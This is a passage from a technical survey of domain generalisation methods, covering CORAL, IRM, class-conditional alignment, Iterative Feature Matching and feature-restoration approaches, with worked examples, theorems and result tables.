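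Because the head is linear, CORAL is approximately Hessian matching. For one example with representation z and predicted class probabilities p, the Hessian is (diag(p) − ppᵀ) ⊗ zzᵀ, where ⊗ multiplies every entry of one matrix by every entry of the other. Matching Hessians therefore roughly matches the second moments of z, as CORAL does.

The claim that IRM aligns the first moments of the features is less exact. The IRM gradient multiplies each representation by its prediction error, which depends on the label. In Colored MNIST, if the classes are equally common, half the digits are red in every domain, so the mean and variance of colour are the same across domains, but the IRM gradients differ. On the DomainBed version of this dataset, CORAL scored only 1.2 points above ERM, while Chen, Si and colleagues gained 8 points by matching gradients and Hessians, with all methods tuned on test-domain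 data.

Their bounds assume that the new domain is a mixture of the training domains. In Colored MNIST, colour matches the label 80% and 90% of the time in the two training domains but 10% of the time in the test domain, so no mixture of the training domains gives the test domain. They defend the assumption by noting that a mixture of enough Gaussians can approximate any smooth distribution, but a learner cannot choose its training domains to fit the new one.

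### When the class proportions differ

Matching whole distributions can destroy information about the classes. Suppose that gazelles make up 50% of the pictures at one camera and 90% at another, and that all the other pictures show zebras. If the distribution of representations is identical at both cameras, any head must predict "gazelle" equally often at both, say for a fraction q of the pictures. At least |q − 0.5| of its predictions are then wrong at the first camera and at least |q − 0.9| at the second, so the two error rates satisfy

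ε₁ + ε₂ ≥ |q − 0.5| + |q − 0.9| ≥ 0.4.

With q = 0.5, the head can be perfect at the first camera, but it is wrong at least 40% of the time at the second. Always answering "gazelle" there would be wrong only 10% of the time. Without the constraint, an encoder could allow perfect accuracy at both cameras.

Partial alignment reduces the conflict. If the two distributions of representations assign every event probabilities within T of each other, the prediction rates can differ by at most T, so the errors must sum to at least 0.4 − T. Perfect accuracy therefore requires T to be at least 0.4.

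Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, prove a bound of this kind for any algorithm that learns invariant representations. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) concludes that such algorithms are fundamentally flawed when label distributions differ, because better alignment then forces a larger joint error. Both papers concern adaptation, where the second domain has no labels, so the classification loss does not include errors there. When both training domains have labels, the classification loss penalises errors in both, which limits the damage from alignment, and λ determines how much of it remains.

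Matching distributions across domains can fail even when class proportions are equal. In a counterexample by Zhao and colleagues, the inputs are numbers, spread evenly between −1 and 0 in one domain and between 1 and 2 in the other. Inputs between −½ and 1½ have label 1 and all others have label 0, so one simple rule is correct in both domains. An encoder that adds 1 to the inputs of the first domain and subtracts 1 from those of the second makes both distributions uniform between 0 and 1. But the inputs with label 1 now fill the upper half of that interval in the first domain and the lower half in the second. Whatever a classifier predicts at a given point is wrong in exactly one domain, so its two error rates always sum to 1.

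Class-conditional alignment avoids both cases. An encoder that outputs 0 for every gazelle and 1 for every zebra has no CDANN penalty and allows perfect accuracy, even though the overall distributions differ between the cameras. In the counterexample, the encoder maps inputs with label 1 to different places in the two domains, which CDANN penalises.

A change in class proportions can still affect accuracy after the features of each class match. Yeom, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions*, bound the loss in a held-out domain by

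R_train + Σ_c |π_new(c) − π_train(c)|·R_train,c + L·Σ_c π_new(c)·W₁(c),

where π(c) is the proportion of class c and R_train,c is the loss on that class in the training domains. W₁(c) measures how far the representations of class c have moved, and L limits how fast the loss changes with the representation. Class-conditional alignment reduces only the last term.

Suppose a model misclassifies 5% of gazelles and 20% of zebras, and it moves from a camera where 50% of the animals are gazelles to one where 90% are. Its error at the first camera is 12.5%, and the middle term adds 10 points to the bound. But the true error falls to 6.5%, because gazelles are easier to classify. The bound can therefore be very pessimistic. At a camera with 90% zebras, the error would rise to 18.5%, even though neither species' features had changed.

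### How much alignment is too much

In *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts*, Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026) varied the weight of a class-conditional alignment penalty on one split of PACS. They then trained a separate classifier, or probe, to identify the training domain from the representation.

| Weight λ | Remaining difference between domains | Probe accuracy | Accuracy on the unseen domain |
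|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.055 | 93.4% | 89.2% |
| 0.001 | 0.026 | 92.5% | 89.2% |
| 0.01 | 0.025 | 89.5% | 91.7% |
| 0.1 | 0.022 | 80.1% | 89.2% |
| 1 | 0.021 | 75.5% | 84.1% |
| 10 | 0.001 | 34.6% | 16.1% |

Domain information falls with each increase in the weight, but accuracy on the unseen domain peaks at a weight of 0.01 and then collapses. At a weight of 10, both the probe, which distinguishes three domains, and the main classifier, which distinguishes seven classes, are close to chance (14.3% for the classifier). The representation has lost nearly all information about domain and class, much as in the single-point solution that Sun and Saenko warned about.

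At the best weight, the probe still identifies the domain 89.5% of the time, so the useful amount of alignment removed very little domain information. The measured difference between domains is also a poor guide, because it halves at the smallest weight while accuracy stays the same. These results come from a single split, and 0.01 is also the weight that Nguyen and colleagues use in all their main experiments, so the best weight may differ for other data. Nobody could find it this way in practice, because the last column requires labels from the unseen domain.

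The number of domains also affects accuracy. On a version of Colored MNIST with rotated digits, Nguyen and colleagues increased the number of training domains from 3 to 17 while keeping the total number of pictures fixed. With a CORAL weight of 1, accuracy peaked at 72.0% with nine domains and fell to 69.4% with 17. With a weight of 500, it peaked at 67.7% with eleven domains and fell to 59.8% with 17. Having fewer pictures per domain may explain some of the decline, but the much steeper fall at the higher weight suggests that alignment contributed too.

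They explain the decline with a theorem. If the features of each class must match exactly across all training domains, adding a domain can never increase the information about the label in the optimal representation, because every new domain adds constraints. The theorem covers all information about the label, including the non-robust kind that alignment is supposed to remove. A loss of information is therefore harmful only if it includes robust features, and the theorem does not establish which features are lost.

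The proposed remedy is to align only some combinations of class and domain. The network has several parallel parts, called experts, and a router sets how much each expert contributes for each image. The alignment penalty applies mainly where an expert handles the same class in both domains. On PACS, aligning every combination lowered accuracy from 89.1% to 87.1% in the same architecture. Selective alignment alone gave 89.0%, about the same as no alignment. Accuracy reached 90.9% only with two additional terms that regulate the router.

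*Generalization Beyond Feature Alignment* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2022) argues that uniform alignment also makes features less diverse. Many units in a network detect the same thing, as when two units both respond to a dog's nose, the paper's example. Suppose one is active for a photograph of a dog and the other for a cartoon dog. Both representations contain the same concept, but a penalty that compares them entry by entry treats them as different, so training pushes both pictures to activate the same units.

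On PACS, they found that methods of this type squeezed the features of each class into a narrow region. Their alternative groups units that respond to the same images and compares only the groups' weighted totals. This spread the features out and raised average accuracy on four DomainBed datasets. Accuracy also rose on a fifth benchmark, which has synthetic training images and real test images. These results do not prove that the more diverse features caused the gains.

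These experiments used contrastive methods, which pull together individual pictures of the same class. CORAL and DANN only require the overall distributions to match, so two dogs may activate different units. The argument still partly applies to them. A unit that detects fur is active for many photographs and few sketches, so CORAL penalises it even when another unit recognises the same animals in sketches.

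### Why one joint loss is not enough

Non-robust features can satisfy a joint loss if they happen to match across the training domains. In Colored MNIST with equally common classes, a representation that contains only colour incurs no penalty under CORAL, MMD or DANN, and it predicts the training labels better than shape does. Increasing λ makes the problem worse, because colour and shape agree more often in one training domain than in the other, and keeping both therefore incurs a penalty that keeping only colour avoids. CDANN and IRM penalise colour because its reliability differs between the training domains, but they would not if its reliability happened to be the same in both.

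Strong alignment also removes useful features. Habitat and the number of trees in the background both vary between cameras, and the same weight λ acts on both. A λ high enough to suppress the trees may also suppress habitat. CDANN does not solve this, because habitat can vary between cameras even within one species, such as one that lives in both savanna and forest.

Staged methods try to separate matching features from choosing them. Some match features on one group of domains after another, so that a coincidental match in one group is kept only if it recurs in the next. Others align the features first, then select among them.

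## Matching features in rounds on separate groups of domains

A non-robust feature can match across several training domains by accident. To address this, Chen and colleagues, who proved the lower bound for ERM described earlier, propose Iterative Feature Matching (IFM). IFM matches features on a small group of domains, discards those that don't match, and repeats this on a new group. It trains the classifier only at the end. In a linear model, the number of domains IFM needs grows with the logarithm of the number of non-robust dimensions, whereas IRM needs more domains than there are non-robust dimensions.

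### The algorithm

The setting is the linear Gaussian model of the ERM bound, in which the input x mixes r robust and d_s non-robust features and has d = r + d_s dimensions. Within each class, only the non-robust features change their mean and covariance between domains. A projection is a matrix U whose rows are perpendicular and have length one, and it reduces x to a shorter vector Ux. The algorithm has five steps:

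1. Split the training domains into disjoint groups.
2. On the first group, find the projection U₁ with the most rows for which the covariance matrix of U₁x, computed within each class, is the same in every domain of the group.
3. On a fresh group, find the largest projection U₂ for which the covariances of U₂U₁x match in the same way.
4. Continue with fresh groups until only r dimensions remain.
5. Fit a classifier to the projected data from all the training domains by ERM.

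In round t, the condition for every domain e in the group is

U_t … U₁ Σₑ U₁ᵀ … U_tᵀ = C_t,

where Σₑ is the covariance of x within a class and C_t can be any matrix. (The printed algorithm matches the second moments E[xxᵀ | y], but the proof uses covariances.)

Choosing the largest matching projection keeps the robust features. These features match in every group, so if a matching projection lacked a robust dimension, adding that dimension would give a larger projection that still matched.

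The 2022 version of the paper implements this by drawing each group at random and using binary search to find the largest workable number of rows of U. For each candidate number, gradient descent minimises the squared differences between the projected covariances, plus a penalty that keeps the rows perpendicular and of length one. The projection counts as matching if this loss is close enough to zero.

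### A worked example

Suppose there are four domains and three features that are uncorrelated within each class. Only feature 1 is robust, so r = 1. The table gives the variances within one class. The last row gives the variance of the equal mix of features 2 and 3, (z₂ + z₃)/√2, which is the average of their variances.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Feature 2 | 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
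| Feature 3 | 0.5 | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| Equal mix of 2 and 3 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2 | 4 |

Round one uses domains A and B. A direction that gives the three features weights a, b and c has variance a² + 4b² + 0.5c² in A and a² + 0.5b² + 4c² in B. These are equal when b² = c², so features 2 and 3 each have different variances in the two domains, but the mixes (z₂ + z₃)/√2 and (z₂ − z₃)/√2 both have equal variances. A matching projection cannot contain both mixes, because the covariance between them is 1.75 in A and −1.75 in B. The largest matching projection therefore has two dimensions, feature 1 and one of the mixes.

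The second round uses domains C and D. The mix has variance 2 in C and 4 in D, so it fails to match across them. The opposite mix would have the same variances and would also fail. Only feature 1 remains, so the classifier trains on that feature.

In an example this small, matching all four domains at once gives the same answer as matching in rounds. Matching A and B requires b² = c², and matching C and D requires b² + 3c² = 2b² + 6c², which forces both weights to zero. C and D alone would be enough, because both non-robust features double their variance from C to D, so the variance of any mix of them doubles too.

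### What fresh domains contribute

Round one selected the mix because it matches in domains A and B, so testing it on them again would give no new information. Domains C and D had no influence on that selection, so a match there too would be a second, independent coincidence.

The example also shows how quickly these coincidences disappear. The difference between two fresh domains' covariance matrices, on the k non-robust dimensions that are left, shows which directions have higher variance in the first domain and which have higher variance in the second. A mix can match only by combining both kinds of direction so that the differences cancel. One mix survives from A to B because one feature's variance falls by 3.5 and the other's rises by 3.5, but none survives from C to D, where both variances rise.

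In general, suppose the difference has k eigenvalues, none of them zero. Either the eigenvectors with positive eigenvalues or those with negative eigenvalues span at least k/2 dimensions. Any subspace with more than k/2 dimensions shares a direction with that span, and the variances differ along that direction. So each new pair of domains leaves at most half of the non-robust dimensions, rounded down. Starting from 32, at most 16, 8, 4, 2, 1 and then 0 remain, which takes six rounds and twelve domains. Starting from 1,000, it takes ten rounds and twenty domains.

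Matching features jointly across all domains can require many more domains than matching them in rounds. A non-robust direction matches in all E domains if its d_s weights satisfy E − 1 quadratic equations. When there are fewer equations than weights, some non-robust directions can match by accident, so with 32 non-robust dimensions it may take 33 domains to rule them all out.

Even with twelve domains, there may well be an accidental direction that matches in all of them. IFM usually discards it, because round one commits to a single subspace of at most 16 non-robust dimensions before using the other ten domains. The direction survives only if the subspace chosen in every round happens to contain it. In a joint search, the projection can adapt to all twelve domains at once.

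Chen and colleagues estimate how many domains joint matching needs by comparing the r × r equations that each domain provides with the r × d unknown weights. This suggests that more than d/r domains are necessary. Research on time series offers an exact result for a closely related problem. Stationary subspace analysis divides a recording into stretches of time, called epochs, which correspond to domains. The aim is to find a projection of the data whose mean and covariance are constant across epochs (*Algebraic Geometric Comparison of Probability Distributions*, 2011). One use is to isolate a brain signal from other activity that drifts as the subject tires.

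Király and Larsen (2013), in *Fano schemes of generic intersections and machine learning*, study when only one projection of the right size matches. They take the differences between covariance matrices to be generic, except that all of them vanish on one r-dimensional subspace. When there are at least two differences, that subspace is the only one of its size exactly if the number of differences exceeds

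2d_s/(r + 1).

For r = 3 and d_s = 32, this means 17 differences, or 18 domains. The result holds over the complex numbers. Over the real numbers, the condition is still sufficient, but fewer domains may be enough, as C and D show.

The figure 33 is higher because Chen and colleagues assume that robust and non-robust features are uncorrelated within each class. A projection can then swap one robust direction for a non-robust direction that happens to match it, and keep everything else. In Király and Larsen's setting, the correlations between the two kinds of feature may also change between epochs, and these changes expose most such swaps.

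### The theorem

For their proof, Chen and colleagues assume that the covariance of the non-robust features in domain e is

Σ̄ₑ + GₑGₑᵀ.

The matrix Σ̄ₑ can be any matrix whose squared norm is at most D, even one chosen by an adversary. The entries of Gₑ are independent standard normal variables, drawn afresh for each domain. This "smoothed" covariance can be nearly worst-case, but its random part makes exact coincidences unlikely.

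In the original Gaussian model of Rosenfeld and colleagues, the covariance is σₑ² times the identity matrix. The variances in all non-robust directions therefore rise or fall together, and a single round on any two domains with different σₑ is enough to identify all of these directions. The smoothed version is harder for a matching method because changes in variance in some directions can offset changes in others.

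Theorem 4.1 states that IFM finishes in O(log d_s) rounds and returns the best classifier that uses only robust features. The probability of failure shrinks exponentially as d_s grows. Each round needs Ω̃(1) domains, where the tilde omits logarithmic factors in D, r and d_s. With those factors included, the total number of domains can grow as log² d_s, though the halving argument above gives log d_s.

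The paper's proof instead starts with a fixed projection onto k non-robust dimensions. The probability that its covariances match across E domains is at most about exp(−c·E·k²) for some constant c. There are infinitely many such projections, but each is close to one in a finite net of roughly exp(k(d_s − k)·log(…)) projections. Adding up the probabilities over the net shows that no projection of this size matches once E exceeds about d_s/k times a logarithmic factor. A constant number of domains, up to that factor, is therefore enough to halve the number of non-robust dimensions.

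Later rounds repeat this calculation in the remaining subspace. The calculation treats the earlier projections as fixed matrices, which is valid only if they do not depend on the random matrices Gₑ of the current group. Using new domains in each round guarantees this. If a round reused old domains, the earlier projections would already depend on those domains' covariances, and the probabilities in the proof would no longer apply.

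This argument is longer than the halving argument, but it proves more. It shows that every projection that retains too many non-robust dimensions has a mismatch above a fixed positive bound. A proof that rules out only exact matches would be of little use with real data, where one can check only for approximate matches.

### Why IRM needs more domains

The smoothed covariances do not help IRM. Chen and colleagues prove in Theorem 4.3 that if there are at most d_s training domains and their non-robust means are linearly independent, some mix of non-robust features has a variance equal to its mean in every training domain.

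In the Gaussian model, a feature f with class means ±m and variance v contributes 2mf/v to the log-odds of the label. If m/v is the same in every domain, the best classifier on f is too, so f is invariant by IRM's definition.

A small example has two domains and two non-robust features, z₁ and z₂. In the first domain, the class means are ±(1, 0) and both variances are 1. In the second, the class means are ±(0, 1) and both variances are 2. The combination f = z₁ + 2z₂ has mean ±1 and variance 5 in the first domain, and mean ±2 and variance 10 in the second. The log-odds are 0.4f in both domains, so f passes the IRM test, but it fails covariance matching because its variance differs between them.

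IRM also favours using f. Within each class, f is independent of the robust features, so its log-odds add to theirs. The resulting classifier is the same in both domains and has a lower training loss than one that uses only the robust features. On its own, f is 67% accurate in the first domain and 74% in the second. If the means change sign in a new domain, these figures fall to 33% and 26%. Rosenfeld and colleagues had already proved that in their model, with too few domains, some solution that satisfies the IRM constraint uses non-robust features and beats the best robust classifier on the training data.

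The proof that such a mix always exists is geometric. Each domain requires the weights u to satisfy uᵀΣₑu = uᵀμₑ, which describes an ellipsoid through the origin. With two non-robust features, two domains give two ellipses in a plane. The ellipses cross at the origin, where their tangents differ because the means μₑ are linearly independent. Two closed curves that cross once must cross again, and the second crossing gives the non-robust solution. In higher dimensions, the number of intersections is even by a theorem from differential topology, so there must be a second one.

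IRM might still succeed with few domains in practice. Arjovsky and colleagues call their theorem on the number of domains "pessimistic", because the number it requires grows with the number of parameters in the representation. In their experiments, two domains were often enough. They suspect this is true of problems where every non-robust feature must have a different relation to the label in each domain.

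Having enough domains does not guarantee success either. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) analyses a family of domains in which inputs and label are single bits. Any two of these domains are enough to determine which predictors are truly invariant, but the practical form of IRM can still fail because it accepts some that are not.

### How many domains other methods need

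*Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2022) gives two methods for the model of Rosenfeld and colleagues. ISR-Mean compares the mean input of one class across domains. These means differ only in non-robust directions, so with d_s + 1 domains their differences span all the directions to remove. ISR-Cov compares covariances and needs two domains with different σₑ. *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (2023) extends ISR-Mean to several classes. Each class gives its own set of differences, so with k classes the number of domains needed falls to ⌈d_s/k⌉ + 1.

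| Method | What it compares | Domains needed | For d_s = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRM | Best classifier in each domain | d_s + 1 | 33 |
| ISR-Mean | Means of one class | d_s + 1 | 33 |
| ISR with k classes | Means of every class | ⌈d_s/k⌉ + 1 | 5 (k = 10) |
| IFM, pairs of domains | Covariances, in rounds | at most 2(⌊log₂ d_s⌋ + 1) | 12 |
| ISR-Cov | Covariances of two domains | 2 | 2 |

The assumptions differ between rows. The figure for IFM allows smoothed covariances, while those for the ISR methods and IRM come from the simpler model, in which IFM would also need only two domains. All the figures assume unlimited data from each domain.

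*How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025) addresses the question in its title without dividing features into robust and non-robust. A learner sees domains drawn at random from a distribution, and its model should do reasonably well on other domains from the same distribution. The paper defines a quantity called the domain shattering dimension and proves that it determines how many domains are necessary. Chen and colleagues' test is harder in one respect, because their test domains reverse the means of the non-robust features and need not be likely under the distribution that produced the training domains.

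The standard benchmarks may have too few domains even when the number required grows only logarithmically. Chen and colleagues note that PACS, VLCS and DomainNet have four to six domains each, while the differences in style between them probably have many dimensions. With one domain held out, DomainNet leaves five for training, enough for two rounds of pairs. Two rounds are certain to remove all the non-robust dimensions only if there are at most three. The wildlife data, with 243 training cameras, would allow 121 rounds. *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (2025) objects to this kind of guarantee in general because requiring "sufficient and diverse training domains" is, it argues, impractical.

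### How it differs from CORAL

Chen and colleagues present IFM as a version of CORAL that is easier to analyse, and they list the differences. Unlike CORAL, IFM requires the rows of its projection to be perpendicular and of length one, which rules out the trivial solution of shrinking all the representations to one point. CORAL minimises the classification loss and the mismatch together, while IFM extracts its features without any classification loss. They call this step unsupervised, though it still uses the labels to compute a separate covariance for each class. CORAL matches all the domains at the last layer, while IFM matches a different group of domains at each of several layers.

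The last two differences make IFM a staged method. A non-robust feature that predicts the label very well has no advantage in the matching rounds, because accuracy plays no part in them. In CORAL, a large enough gain in accuracy can outweigh the penalty for a mismatch.

### Experiments

The first experiment closely follows the model. Each domain has 1,000 examples with 3 robust and 32 non-robust features. The robust features have mean 1 and variance 1, so the best robust classifier has an accuracy of Φ(√3) ≈ 95.8%. The non-robust means come from a normal distribution with variance 10, and the covariances are GₑGₑᵀ. Chen and colleagues varied the number of training domains from 3 to 15, always fewer than the 33 that IRM needs in theory.

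The paper plots the accuracies without listing them. For the same number of training domains, IFM had the highest test accuracy, and both IFM and CORAL needed far fewer domains than ERM and IRM. IFM with a separate group of domains for each layer did almost as well as IFM with all the domains at every layer.

The second experiment, Noised MNIST, adds a row of 28 noise pixels to pictures of handwritten digits. Each digit class has its own average noise pattern, which is the same in all twelve training domains, but the covariance of the noise varies between domains. In the test domains, each picture has the noise pattern of a randomly chosen class. The noise therefore predicts the digit in training but not at test, and the varying covariance is the only sign in the training domains that the noise is a non-robust feature.

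Chen and colleagues did not run IFM itself on these pictures. They explain that, with these networks, matching without a classification loss would not produce features informative about the digit. Instead, they tested parts of the idea inside CORAL and kept the classification loss. One version matches features only at the last layer, one matches all twelve domains at every layer, and one matches a separate group of domains at each layer. The table gives test accuracy for three networks, identified by their layer widths.

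| Method | One layer: 24 | Shrinking: 128, 50, 24 | Constant: 24, 24, 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 58.6% | 56.0% | 62.1% |
| IRM | 59.0% | 56.1% | 62.3% |
| CORAL, last layer only | 69.1% | 65.2% | 67.2% |
| CORAL, separate groups | 69.1% | 75.5% | 70.6% |
| CORAL, all domains at every layer | 69.1% | 77.9% | 70.4% |

Matching at several layers helped most in the network whose layers get narrower, where it added 10.3 points with separate groups and 12.7 with all domains. In the network of constant width it added just over 3 points, and the result was hardly better than the one-layer network's. This fits the theory, in which each round must reduce the number of dimensions.

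The proof depends on separate groups of domains, but using them did not improve accuracy. They lowered accuracy by 2.4 points in the shrinking network and made no clear difference in the constant network. Chen and colleagues recommend them because they save computation. With a classification loss at every layer, the layers also train together, which breaks the independence between later groups and earlier projections that the proof requires. The experiment therefore supports gradual matching at several layers, but it does not test whether using new domains in each round prevents accidental matches.

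Chen and colleagues also chose the learning rate and penalty weights that gave the highest accuracy on the test domains. They did this for every method, so the comparison is fair in that sense, but the small differences in the table are hard to interpret.

### Limits of the guarantee

The theorem covers only linear mixtures, and Chen and colleagues name non-linear mixtures as an open problem. The pixels of a photograph, for example, are not a weighted sum of "animal" and "background" features that one matrix could separate.

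It also assumes unlimited examples in each domain. With 1,000 examples in two equal classes, the estimated variance of a Gaussian feature has a standard error of about 6% of the true value. The variance of a robust feature could easily be estimated as 0.95 in one domain and 1.06 in another when the true value is 1 in both. The algorithm therefore needs a tolerance for such differences. If the tolerance is too strict, the algorithm will discard robust features, and if it is too loose, the algorithm will keep non-robust features whose variance changes only slightly.

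IFM also needs r, the number of robust dimensions, to determine when to stop. If r is set too high, IFM stops while non-robust dimensions remain, and if r is set too low, it never stops, because the largest matching projection always retains every robust dimension. With unlimited data, IFM could instead stop after the first round that removes nothing, because a fresh pair of domains removes at least half of any remaining non-robust dimensions. With finite data, whether a round has removed anything depends on the tolerance. Sundararajan, Pipiras and Pourahmadi (2019), in *Stationary subspace analysis of nonstationary covariance processes*, derive statistical tests for the corresponding number in time series, which suggests that r could be estimated from data. Their tests are for zero-mean series whose covariance changes over time, so they would need adapting for data divided into separate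 domains and classes.

A more basic assumption is that covariance distinguishes the two kinds of feature. Covariance matching would keep a non-robust feature that has variance 1 in every domain but class means of ±1 in some domains and ∓1 in others. The theorem excludes this case because the random matrices Gₑ change the covariance of every non-robust feature. IFM can also discard a robust feature. A feature with mean ±1 and variance 5 at one camera and mean ±2 and variance 10 at another has the same relation to the label at both. If that ratio of mean to variance held at every camera, the feature would be robust, but IFM would discard it.

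Discarded features do not return in later rounds. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* warns that matching can discard predictive information that only some of the domains share. IFM would lose such information in the first group where the information fails to match, even if a future domain also shared it.

Chen and colleagues also give an easier solution for this model in an appendix. Their algorithm needs only two domains, however many non-robust dimensions there are. It takes one class and subtracts its covariance matrix in the second domain from its covariance matrix in the first. It then removes every direction in which the difference is not zero and fits a classifier to the remaining directions. For domains A and B in the worked example, the difference is a diagonal matrix with entries 0, 3.5 and −3.5. Only the entry for feature 1 is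 zero, so the algorithm finds that feature without using domains C or D.

It succeeds with less data because it uses information that IFM ignores. The equal mix has the same variance in A and B, but its covariance with the opposite mix changes from 1.75 in A to −1.75 in B. The subtraction detects this change. IFM compares only the features inside the projection, so it cannot detect the change once the opposite mix is outside.

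Chen and colleagues call the simple algorithm "extremely brittle" because it relies on very specific aspects of the model, such as robust and non-robust features being uncorrelated within each class. If feature 1 were slightly correlated with feature 2 in A but not in B, its row in the difference would no longer be zero, and the method would find no robust direction. IFM's guarantee would also no longer hold, even though feature 1 would still have the same variance in every domain.

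They also argue that the simple algorithm cannot extend to other settings, whereas feature matching already works with deep networks. This may be too pessimistic, because ISR-Cov also uses the covariances of two domains, and Wang, Si and colleagues report that it improved worst-case accuracy when they applied it to the features of trained networks. Chen and colleagues say they aimed to explain why feature matching can outperform ERM and IRM, and the theorem does so for this model. It does not show that matching in rounds is the most efficient way to find robust features, even in this model.

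## Aligning features first and splitting them afterwards

Once Iterative Feature Matching discards a feature, it cannot recover it in a later round. Some methods for deep networks add a step that can recover discarded features, and others divide the features that remain after alignment. In most of these methods, the steps are successive modules of one network that train together, so the order of the steps is the order in which data passes through the modules, not the order in which they are trained.

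### Recovering useful features from the residue

Jin, Lan and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Alignment and Restoration for Domain Generalization and Adaptation*, start from the premise that alignment destroys useful information. Suppose the training domains are photographs, paintings and sketches. Shape distinguishes a horse from a sheep in all three, but texture does so only in photographs and paintings. A representation made to match across all three will tend to keep shape and lose texture, although texture would help with many new pictures.

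Their method, FAR, starts from the feature map F that a ResNet-18 computes from a picture. This is an array of numbers with a height, a width and several hundred channels. FAR then works in five steps:

1. A gate multiplies each entry of F by a number m between 0 and 1, which gives the aligned features A = mF. Each m is the product of a weight for the channel and a weight for the position in the picture.
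2. An alignment loss penalises differences between the domains in the mean and variance of A.
3. Subtraction gives the residue R = F − A.
4. Another gate, with values g between 0 and 1, splits the residue into R⁺ = gR, which should help classification, and R⁻ = (1 − g)R, which should not.
5. The classifier head makes its prediction from A + R⁺.

A special loss trains the split in step 4. Write E(·) for the entropy of the head's prediction, which is zero when the head is certain of one class and largest when it considers all classes equally likely. The loss is

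softplus(E(A + R⁺) − E(A)) + softplus(E(A) − E(A + R⁻)),

where softplus(t) = ln(1 + eᵗ). It falls when adding R⁺ makes the prediction more certain and when adding R⁻ makes it less certain. Suppose the head has to choose between horse and sheep, and it gives "horse" a probability of 70% from A alone, 90% from A + R⁺ and 50% from A + R⁻. The loss is then 1.21, compared with 1.39 if neither part of the residue changed the prediction.

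Each training step applies all the losses, but they update different parts of the network. According to the pseudocode, the classification loss updates everything, the alignment loss updates only the first gate, and the entropy loss updates only the restoration module. CORAL and DANN backpropagate their penalties into the encoder, which can then stop computing texture altogether. In FAR, the alignment loss can only weaken texture at the gate, so F still contains texture.

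A line of algebra shows what restoration does to the features that alignment has turned down:

A + R⁺ = mF + g(1 − m)F = [m + g(1 − m)]F.

If the first gate reduces texture to m = 0.2 of its original strength and the second gate has g = 0.5, texture reaches the head at 0.6 of that strength. With g = 1, it returns in full. Habitat could return the same way in the wildlife pictures. This answers the complaint because a feature no longer has to match across domains to reach the classifier.

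However, FAR does not separate robust from non-robust features. The entropy loss uses neither the label nor the domain, and it falls whenever a feature makes predictions more certain. In Colored MNIST, colour does this in both training domains, and using colour also lowers the classification loss. FAR can therefore restore the number of trees in the background along with the habitat. Jin and colleagues measured how much the features differ between domains at each stage, and found that the difference fell sharply from F to A and rose again after restoration. They attribute the rise to the recovered task-relevant features, but the measurement cannot show whether those features would still predict the label in a new domain.

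The ablations add the components one at a time. Digit-Five combines five digit image datasets, and mini-DomainNet is a subset of DomainNet with four styles.

| Version | Digit-Five | mini-DomainNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 77.71% | 53.14% |
| Alignment of F, no gates | 82.46% | 53.81% |
| First gate, alignment of A | 85.85% | 54.92% |
| Restoration added, no entropy loss | 88.85% | 55.88% |
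| Full FAR | 90.39% | 57.03% |

Restoration adds 3.00 and 0.96 points, and its entropy loss adds another 1.54 and 1.15. The loss's comparison with A seems to matter. When Jin and colleagues instead minimised the entropy for A + R⁺ and maximised it for A + R⁻, accuracy on Digit-Five was 88.67%, no better than with no entropy loss.

These are domain adaptation experiments, in which the network also trains on unlabelled pictures from the test domain. For domain generalisation, the paper compares full FAR with ordinary training and with earlier published methods. FAR reached 81.7% on PACS and 66.0% on Office-Home, compared with 79.5% and 64.7% for ordinary training. This comparison does not include FAR without restoration, so the results do not show which step produced the gains.

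The algebra also suggests a simpler explanation for the ablations. Since the two gates together act as one weaker gate, restoration partly undoes the alignment. Too much alignment is harmful in itself, so reducing the weight of the alignment loss might have helped as much as restoration did. None of the versions in the table tests this.

A later design from the same group removes information by a fixed formula. Jin, Lan and colleagues (2021), in *Style Normalization and Restitution for Domain Generalization and Adaptation*, apply instance normalisation, which subtracts each channel's mean over the picture and divides by its standard deviation. This removes much of the contrast and lighting, along with some information about the class. A gate with one value a per channel then returns part of what the normalisation removed. If F̃ is the normalised feature map, the output is

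F̃ + a(F − F̃) = (1 − a)F̃ + aF,

so each channel ends up somewhere between its normalised and its original form. The formula needs no domain labels, because it treats every picture separately. But it can remove only differences that appear in a channel's mean and spread, and it would not remove a dead tree from the background.

### A theoretical case for keeping more

Nguyen, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Trade-off Between Reconstruction Loss and Feature Alignment for Domain Generalization*, give a reason for not relying on aligned features alone. They prove a lower bound on the information about the label Y that a representation Z contains in a new domain:

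I_new(Y; Z) ≥ max{ I_train(Y; Z) − W(K), I_new(Y; X) − Q(L) }.

Here K measures how much the joint distribution of label and representation differs between a training domain and the new one. L is a decoder's error in reconstructing the image X from Z. W and Q are increasing functions that are zero at zero. Alignment is meant to make K small, but if the domains share few predictive features, I_train(Y; Z) is small too and the first expression guarantees little. The second still provides some guarantee as long as Z retains enough detail to reconstruct the image. Nguyen and colleagues therefore add a reconstruction loss to existing methods such as CORAL and IRM.

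An encoder cannot align domains that differ without discarding some information. If it loses nothing, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the domains, a standard measure of difference, is exactly the same for the representations as for the original pictures.

Reconstruction preserves the trees as faithfully as the animals. The bound, like the theorem of Long and colleagues, includes information that only a classifier fitted to the new domain could use. FAR is more selective because it restores only what helps on the training domains, but helping there is not evidence of robustness.

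### Dividing what two domains share

*Exploring Robust Features for Improving Adversarial Robustness* starts from the part of the representation that the domains share. Wang and colleagues treat clean images and attacked versions of them as the two domains, and use "robust" in the adversarial sense throughout.

A shared network turns the clean picture and its attacked copy into intermediate features, and three encoders divide these into robust, non-robust and domain-specific parts. The division involves two questions. A domain discriminator addresses whether a feature reveals that the picture has been attacked. The domain-specific encoder trains to help the discriminator, and the other two train to fool it. The remaining question is what the shared features predict under attack:

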